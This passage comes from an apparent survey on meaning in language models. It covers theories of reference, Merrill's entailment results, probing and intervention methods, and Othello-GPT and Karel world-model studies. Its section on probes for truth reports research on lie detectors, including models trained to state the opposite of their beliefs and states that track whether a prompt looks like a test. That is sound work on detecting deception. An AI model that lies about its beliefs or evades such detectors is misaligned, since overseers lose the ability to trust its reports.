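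An older objection is that structural similarity is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against a theory of Bertrand Russell's. Three coins on a table could have the same distances between them as a model's vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "boat", but the words do not refer to the coins. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance between a model's vectors is fixed, so nobody can choose one afterwards to produce a match. Tens of thousands of words are also much less likely than three to match an unrelated set of objects by accident.

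The philosopher Nicholas Shea also requires that the system use the similarity, and that the similarity help explain the system's success. Søgaard thinks language models meet this requirement. He cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of knowledge bases or of models for other languages. This correlation is suggestive, but it could also arise if better training improved both the match and performance. Also, in dictionary extraction the researchers do the matching, and the model's success at predicting text does not depend on it.

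### Causal chains

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and they pass it on to others. Someone at the end of the chain can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, or while having mostly false beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. The words in the training text already refer to things, and a model could inherit their reference if it belongs to the same linguistic community. Its words would then have referential meaning even if its picture of the world was poor.

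The main objection is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in the training text. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a name by repeating it involuntarily. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) propose "bibliotechnism", the view that a model is a cultural technology, something like a library, and that its outputs get their meaning from the people who wrote the original text. This resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that a photocopied book is meaningful.

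Lederman and Mahowald also note that models seem able to coin names, which is a problem for their own view. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls one tower "Old Marrow". A user asks it to make Old Marrow taller, and it redraws the right tower. The name seems to refer to the tower, but nobody who wrote the training text used it that way, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if beliefs and intentions provide the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour, then the model has them, including the intention to name the tower. This solves the puzzle by granting models the beliefs and intentions that sceptics deny they have, and it gives up the simplicity that made the comparison with a library attractive. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might have without full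 beliefs or intentions.

Søgaard objects that causal chains are too permissive. He imagines two models trained on the same text, which includes one example of someone slamming a door. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one does so because it links "slams" with "door", and the other because it links "Benny" with "door". Their causal connections to the text are the same, though one seems to understand the sentence better. Even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be part of the chain. This is a strong objection to the claim that causal chains are sufficient for understanding. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they are a source of reference, because names on a photocopied page still refer even though the photocopier understands nothing.

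### Feedback training

A state inside a system represents something only if it can be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and would never be mistaken. Many philosophers say that the state is wrong when a bee causes it because its function is to detect flies. It has this function because it helped the frog's ancestors survive by detecting flies.

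Training could give a model's internal states functions in a similar way. Pretraining favours states that help predict tokens, which gives them linguistic functions. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training on human feedback can add functions concerning the world, because people reward factually accurate answers. Suppose an internal state affects whether a model names Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia. If feedback preserves the state because it leads to the true answer, the state acquires the function of tracking a fact about Australia. A wrong value is then an error about Australia as well as a bad prediction of text. On this account, such functions give the model's internal states referential meaning, and cameras and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Harnad, by contrast, thought that a system needed sensory contact with things.

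Feedback may not select for truth. Raters reward what they believe or like, so a state could instead acquire the function of tracking their approval. Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids this, but only where such tasks exist. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, also thinks that feedback mostly adjusts a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities alone, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. Mollo and Millière could accept this, because their claim is about a state's function, which could change while the model's abilities stayed the same.

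Søgaard objects to the idea that feedback gives chatbots a kind of meaning that base models lack, which he attributes to Mollo and Millière and to the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Suppose a base model, A, is already so good at dialogue that feedback training leaves every weight unchanged. The resulting chatbot, B, is identical to A, but on the feedback account B's words refer and A's do not. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then copied both models many times, some copies would understand language and others with the same weights would not.

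People who think causal history matters will not change their minds just because two identical systems differ in understanding. They already accept such a difference in the case of the AI therapist that understands Alex but not her double. They could also say that feedback which changed nothing gave B no new functions. Another of Søgaard's cases makes this reply harder to defend. If a certain amount of outside influence is enough for understanding and slightly less is not, then two models could differ only in the hundredth decimal place of a single weight, and only one of them would understand. A defender would probably have to say that functions, and the understanding that depends on them, come in degrees.

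A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes that functions come from what people use a system for, not from its training history. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then the parts that help it do so have that function, even if no engineer knows about them. The abstract compares these parts to the minerals that made Roman concrete resist seawater, which the Romans knew nothing about. On this proposal, A and B represent the same things as long as people use them for the same purpose. But a similar puzzle remains, because two identical copies would represent different things if people used one to answer factual questions and the other to write fiction.

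### Søgaard's map of the positions

Søgaard sorts existing views by whether they credit models with inferential meaning, whether they credit them with referential meaning, and where that reference comes from. He finds five positions in the literature and proposes a sixth.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
| Inferential only | Yes | No |
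| Structural similarity | Yes | Yes, from internal structure |
| Causal chains | Yes | Yes, from links to people and their text |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, from both internal structure and causal links |

He places Searle, and Bender and Koller, in the all-syntax position, but suspects that if pressed they would accept the inferential-only position and just decline to call inferential meaning "semantics". He intends his argument from dictionaries to refute the inferential-only position and his argument from identical models to refute the chatbots-only position.

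That leaves internal structure and causal links, which he combines because they suit different words. Colour words get their meaning most naturally from an internal structure that mirrors the relations among colours, and proper names from a causal chain of speakers. He also argues that causal links to the outside world cannot be the whole explanation, because training starts from random weights, which affect the finished model. He concedes that different starting weights often lead to similar internal structures.

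The combined position has the advantage that no single mechanism has to account for every word, but it still needs a rule for when the mechanisms conflict. If the training text mixed up two chemists called Robert Hale, a model's information might fit one of them while the chain behind a particular use of the name led to the other. Søgaard does not explain which chemist the model's use of the name would then refer to.

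### How much meaning can a learner recover from text?

These accounts assume that text carries enough information about meaning for a model to learn from. The computer scientist William Merrill and co-authors studied this assumption mathematically, first for programming languages and then for sentences.

A unit test, like those discussed in the debate about Bender and Koller's Java example, asserts that two expressions have the same value. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from this idea and imagines a learner that can check, any number of times, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is far more help than a real training set provides. The learner succeeds if it can turn expressions into representations from which a second program can tell whether any two expressions have the same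 value in any given context.

The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first that does. For both "2+2" and "1+3" it might stop at "4", so both get the same number, which shows that they are equal.

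The method fails when an expression's value can depend on its context, as with variables in programs and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which programs test whether a number n is less than M. M is fixed within each language, but across the family it can be any whole number or infinity. If a learner finds that every n up to a million is less than M, M could still be a million and one, or infinite. Merrill and colleagues prove that no program can meet their standard for the whole family with a finite number of questions.

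The theorem sets a limit on exact learning in the worst case. A person restricted to the same questions could not find out whether M was infinite either, so the theorem does not identify anything people can do that language models cannot. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to understand than code.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

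In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reach a more positive result about entailment, which is one part of inferential meaning. They ask whether someone who knew only the probabilities of texts could work out which sentences entail which. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true.

In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe and the option of stopping. Suppose speakers are split equally between those who believe John has no cats, those who believe he has exactly one, and those who believe he has exactly two, and that the language contains only three sentences.

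| What the speaker believes | What the speaker may do next | Probability of each option |
|---|---|---|
| John has no cats | Say "John has no cats", or stop | 1/2 |
| John has one cat | Say "John has a cat", or stop | 1/2 |
| John has two cats | Say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats", or stop | 1/3 |

Let x be "John has two cats" and y be "John has a cat", and let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Only speakers who believe in two cats ever say x, so

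p(x, y) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
p(x, x) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

The two are equal because anyone who says x also believes y, and is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. In the other direction,

p(y, x) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
p(y, y) = (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 13/108

For speakers of this kind, x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x). If x is "John has a cat" and y is "John has two cats", these probabilities differ, because some people who say x do not believe y. The test shows that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" but not the reverse, without using any information about cats.

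Real speakers do not pick true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. After saying x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × I(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x, c is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. The theorem also assumes an ideal language model, one that has learned the exact probability of every text. The entailment test is then

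p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops. The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information, so the comparison depends only on the costs of saying y and of stopping. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. Repeating y adds no information either, so both sides come to exp(c(end) − c(y)).

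The formula also works for the cat example. For "two cats entail a cat", both sides equal 1. For "a cat entails two cats", the left side is (1/27) / (13/108), or 4/13, and the right side is 1.

Merrill and colleagues originally stated that the two sides are equal if and only if x entails y. According to a later correction, they are still equal whenever x entails y, but they can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x.

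The theorem is a good answer to the claim that text contains no trace of meaning, because speakers choose their words partly for what the words mean, and their choices affect the probabilities. But the formula does not determine what the words refer to. If text in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* had the same statistics as text in English, the formula would give the same results for both, even though the words were about different things.

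The theorem also doesn't show that a real model learns entailment. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula also depends on the probability of saying y twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate. In a simulation with three possible situations and seven utterances, a simple model trained on text from artificial Gricean speakers did separate entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance.

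### Testing the formula on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They took pairs of sentences that people had already labelled for entailment, and used the models' probabilities to compute

score = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

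In theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished the two groups better than chance, but the entailed pairs tended to have the higher scores. The reversed test, which treats a higher score as a sign of entailment, worked better for models that predicted text better, and it improved over the course of one model's training. Sentences that differed in "and" and "or" mostly followed the theory.

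To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundancy in books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis, as in a restaurant review that complains of a lemon in the beer and then adds "Not an orange- a lemon". They also state conclusions after giving their reasons. Merrill and colleagues found that repetition to guard against misunderstanding could not explain the reversal. Explanations might account for it, because a conclusion is easier to understand after reading the reasons for it.

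The experiment is evidence that models' probabilities carry some information about entailment. It is also evidence against the 2022 theory as a description of how people write, because the test works only when its sign is the reverse of what the theory predicts. However, entailed sentences often share words and topics with the sentences that entail them, and this alone could make them more probable. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a baseline that used only sentence length, which does not rule out an effect of shared words.

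## How researchers look for meaning inside a model

When a model's outputs fit more than one explanation, researchers can examine the activations that produced them. They often develop their methods on properties with known answers, such as grammatical number. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can then test whether this happens because some internal state represents the subject as plural.

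According to Millière and Buckner, philosophical theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. A state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents (the information condition), and that information must guide what the system does next (the use condition). Tree rings meet only the information condition, because they carry information about the tree's age but the tree doesn't use it. Researchers can turn each condition into a test, and Millière and Buckner describe a further test based on the model's mistakes.

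### The information test

A researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, runs the model on them, and saves the activations from one layer at one position. In "The keys to the cabinet", a good position is "cabinet", the last word before the verb. "Cabinet" is singular, so any sign of a plural subject there must have come from earlier in the sentence. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations, to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. The probe's score on sentences it wasn't trained on shows how well it generalises.

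A linear probe computes

p(plural | r) = σ(θᵀr + b)

Here r is the vector of activations. Training determines θ, a vector of the same length, and b, a single number. The term θᵀr is the sum of the products of the matching entries of θ and r. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. As an invented example, suppose r = (2, −1), θ = (1.5, 0.5) and b = 0. Then θᵀr = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probe gives a probability of 0.92 that the subject is plural.

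In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. They hid the verb, so the vector at its position initially contained no information about whether the verb was singular or plural. By the middle layers, a probe could extract nearly all of this information from that position, so the information must have come from the rest of the sentence.

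### When the probe learns the answer itself

A probe's high accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the model has learned. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to work out any property of the sentence. In the extreme case, the activations are only a copy of the text, and the probe has learned all the grammar from its own training data.

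Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of an early model called ELMo. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. "Keys" might always have label 12, for example. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. Hewitt and Liang define

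selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored slightly higher than the linear one on parts of speech, but it could also memorise most of the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

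*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label never changes, so the best probe for the control task just memorises each word's label. The objection is fair, and it means that high selectivity rules out only one shortcut, memorisation. Researchers have to design a separate control for each other shortcut they suspect.

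*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

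### The use test

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if it does not. To find out which kind BERT had for grammatical number, they erased that information and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form.

The erasure removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction:

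r′ = r − (θᵀr / ‖θ‖²) θ

In the invented example, θᵀr is 2.5 and ‖θ‖² is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, so the formula subtracts θ once and leaves (0.5, −1.5). The probe now gives a probability of 0.5, as it would for any activation treated this way. Subtracting θ twice would flip the value, leaving (−1, −2) and a probability of 0.08. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", that is evidence that the model was using the information.

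Other directions may also carry number, so Lasri and colleagues kept erasing directions and training new probes until no linear probe could extract it. BERT's accuracy on verbs fell. Erasing number at the subject lowered accuracy only in the first eight layers, and erasing it at the verb lowered accuracy only after the ninth, which suggests that the information had moved from the subject to the verb. Most of it moved indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when the researchers stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, but by up to 40% when they stopped every word from doing so.

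Erasure could also reduce accuracy by damaging the activations in general. To check for this, Lasri and colleagues took the directions they had learned from verbs and erased them at the subject noun, which did not hurt performance. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, and also indicates that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs.

### The error test

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If it did so because it represented the subject as singular, researchers should be able to use a probe to decode "singular" from its activations, and editing those activations to represent a plural subject should make the model continue with "are".

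In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. In the network's second layer, their probes identified the subject's number with about 90% accuracy in sentences where the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, but only 62% in sentences where it did the reverse. In the sentences the model got wrong, accuracy fell below chance just after a distracting noun such as "cabinet", meaning the probes identified the wrong number more often than the right one. Accuracy was already lower at the subject, so the problem began before the distracting noun.

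They then paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations slightly to move the probe's answer towards the correct grammatical number, and let the network process the rest of the sentence as usual. Before the adjustment, the network scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher is better). After it, "suggests" was clearly ahead, at −5.69 against −6.44. Accuracy over the whole test rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

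This is good evidence that the network used the information, because the adjustment came several words before the verb and had to affect everything in between. But it removed only about a third of the errors on the original sentences. The remaining errors may have had different causes, or the probe may have captured only part of how the network encoded number.

### Probes for truth

Grammatical number is an easy case because researchers know the right answer and can separate it from most of its likely correlates. They have had more trouble probing for truth. A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true might work as a lie detector.

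In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b model. They then tested the probes on a subject left out of the training, and also on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are their results for the model's last layer:

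| Subject of test | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Across three layers and two subjects, five of the six probes scored lower. After further training that included the original statements about the test subject and negated statements about the other subject, no probe scored above 63% on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

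These results count against the probes, but they do not show that the model lacked a representation of truth. *Truth is Universal*, a later response to the problem, describes a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But probes for truth still have similar faults. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. They also built datasets in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it, such as how probable the response was or whether it complied with an instruction. Many of the probes tracked that property instead of truth.

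A lie detector also has to identify what the model believes, which may differ from what is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but they did much worse on the models trained to lie. A detector that used the models' written reasoning remained accurate, partly because the check had favoured beliefs that showed up in such reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

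### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interventions avoid some of the problems with probes, but they can also mislead. Researchers often use them to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm, such as "find the subject's number, then choose a verb to match". They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the subject's number. They then run the model on both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copy those coordinates from the first run into the second, convert the result back into activations, and finish the second run. If the model follows the algorithm, "is" should now be more likely than "are" as the next word. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps that give the predicted output.

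Most studies allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some set of activations that would lead to each possible output.
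4. The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

The reason resembles the problem with powerful probes. If every input produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from their activations and supply whatever new activation leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself then contains the algorithm, this can work even if the network doesn't implement it.

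Sutter and colleagues tested this on small Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, they achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from one set of sentences will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. Linear maps also followed the model's progress during training more closely than flexible ones did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. There is also strong evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide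 how flexible a map should be.

This is a serious problem when researchers choose the map freely and report only a high score. It is much less serious if they fix the type of map in advance, test it on new words and find that the same analysis scores poorly on an untrained network.

### Reading activations in plain language

A probe can find only the property a researcher trains it to find. Newer methods use language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles matched or beat existing methods on tests of uncovering a model's hidden traits.

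Like a powerful probe, an oracle can work out an answer itself instead of reading it from the activation. Given an activation from "The keys to the cabinet", it might recover the text and then infer that the subject is plural. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could learn from the input text alone. Oracles' answers can also be vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of their free-text answers in a test on safety tasks were too generic to check.

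Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a different training method, which does not need correct answers. One copy of a model turns an activation, h, into a short description, z. A second copy turns the description back into an activation, AR(z). Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between the two activations small:

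‖h − AR(z)‖²

In the trained systems, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation among activations. The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text the model was reading. They were more reliable about general themes than about specific details.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. For example, the description "the words 'The keys to the cabinet'" might be enough to rebuild an activation without showing whether that activation affects the verb. A false description could also work if the second copy had learned which activation went with it.

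Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, a description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, with the line usually ending in "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme. Claims about beliefs are harder to check this way. Šekrst and Geld point out that when a model is described as believing it is being tested, the underlying state might only track how artificial the prompt looks, and that such a state would respond to many interventions in the same way as a belief.

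Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training made plain-language descriptions of a model's activations more useful for predicting its behaviour, but also added more unsupported details. A modified training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details. For now, such descriptions are better for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

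### What a state is about

If a state in a model passes all three tests for grammatical number, with suitable controls, the model carries information about the subject's number, uses it to choose the verb, and gets at least some verbs wrong because the state has the wrong value. On a model-based account of understanding, such a state could be part of understanding English grammar, while on an ability-based account it is evidence that the model's success will extend to new sentences.

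The tests don't show exactly what the state represents. It might represent that the noun is plural, that there is more than one key, or that the next verb should be "are". Further experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities. "Scissors" takes "are" even when there is only one pair, so a state that tracked the number of objects should differ between "scissors" and "keys".

Experiments alone cannot settle what would make the state mistaken. A researcher who says that the state has the wrong value already assumes that it should match the subject's number. Millière and Buckner argue that this standard has to come from a theory of content, which specifies what a state is supposed to track. Without such a theory, the tests show that the state is a cause of the model's behaviour, but not that it is a representation that could be right or wrong.

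The usual candidate is the theory from the frog example, that a state's function comes from the history that selected it. On that theory, pretraining gives the state the function of tracking the subject's number, so a singular value for "keys" is an error. The theory works well for grammar, because grammatical number is a feature of the text that the model learned to predict. Anyone who says that a state represents the keys themselves needs either another source for its function, such as feedback training, or a different theory of content.

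## What has been found inside models about the world

To find out whether a model represents the situations a text describes, as well as properties of the text such as grammatical number, researchers need to know exactly what those situations were. They rarely do for ordinary text, so many have trained small models on artificial worlds, such as a board game or a street map, where they can calculate the true state of the world at every step.

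*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, orders such findings by what a model connects. In conceptual understanding, one internal representation connects the many ways the same thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects concepts into facts, such as a certain bridge being in San Francisco, and may update them as the situation changes. In principled understanding, a compact procedure connects many facts and gives the right answer in new cases.

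### Concepts that cross languages

A layer can represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, so a single unit rarely stands for one concept. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list corresponds to a candidate concept, usually called a feature.

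Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when text in any of several languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it did not simply represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A later study found a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

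A feature that responds to several languages and to pictures cannot be tracking one word or its usual neighbours, so this is good evidence of a shared concept. Claude 3 Sonnet also took images as input, however, so the finding doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn such a concept. The steering result shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but it reveals little about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum. Researchers disagree about how often sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses.

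A model's weights can connect such concepts into facts. In a simplified example from Beckmann and Queloz, activity along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction increases activity along a "San Francisco" direction. A model that follows a story or a game must also track facts that change.

### An Othello board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares besides the one where the new disc is placed.

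In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and its vocabulary was just 60 squares. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 tournament games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another model on random games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

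They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A small neural network got as few as 1.7% wrong on the model trained on random games, but about 25% wrong on a network with random weights. As with the probes for parts of speech, a powerful probe might have computed part of the answer itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by using probes that instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

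| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task, because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn, whichever colour is playing.

Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The results on these impossible boards are the strongest part of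 the evidence, because the model cannot have copied its answers from games in its training data. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the model identifies empty squares. In the first layer, parts of the attention mechanism copy the names of squares already played to later positions in the list. The direction for "empty" is almost exactly opposite to this "played" signal. After that step alone, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

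The internal layout may also resemble the board. When Beckmann and Queloz reduced the probes' directions to two dimensions, neighbouring squares lay next to each other in a rough grid. Some philosophers think this kind of structural similarity could give a model referential meaning. But Li and colleagues saw a weaker grid even in a network with random weights, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses the layout.

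### What a program does

Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get the meaning of code from examples of its results, but only if the learner's developer had equipped it to interpret them. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested an ordinary language model that had not been equipped this way. They used Karel, a teaching language whose commands make a robot on a grid move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers.

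Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The texts never included the states in between. The 500,000 programs were random sequences of six to ten commands. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that produced the right result in all five cases 92.4% of the time. After three quarters of the training, the figure was only about 25%.

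Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict, from the model's activations, the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command the model wrote. The probes did well, but the activations might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probes might have learned to carry out those commands themselves.

The control experiment keeps the programs and activations the same but changes what the commands mean. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turnRight, move". With the usual meanings, the robot ends up one square to the east. With left and right swapped, it ends up one square to the west. In a more extreme version, "turnRight" means move forward and "move" means turn left, so the robot goes one square north and then faces west. If the activations held only a list of commands, a new probe should learn any of these meanings about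 equally well.

| Probe | Usual meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

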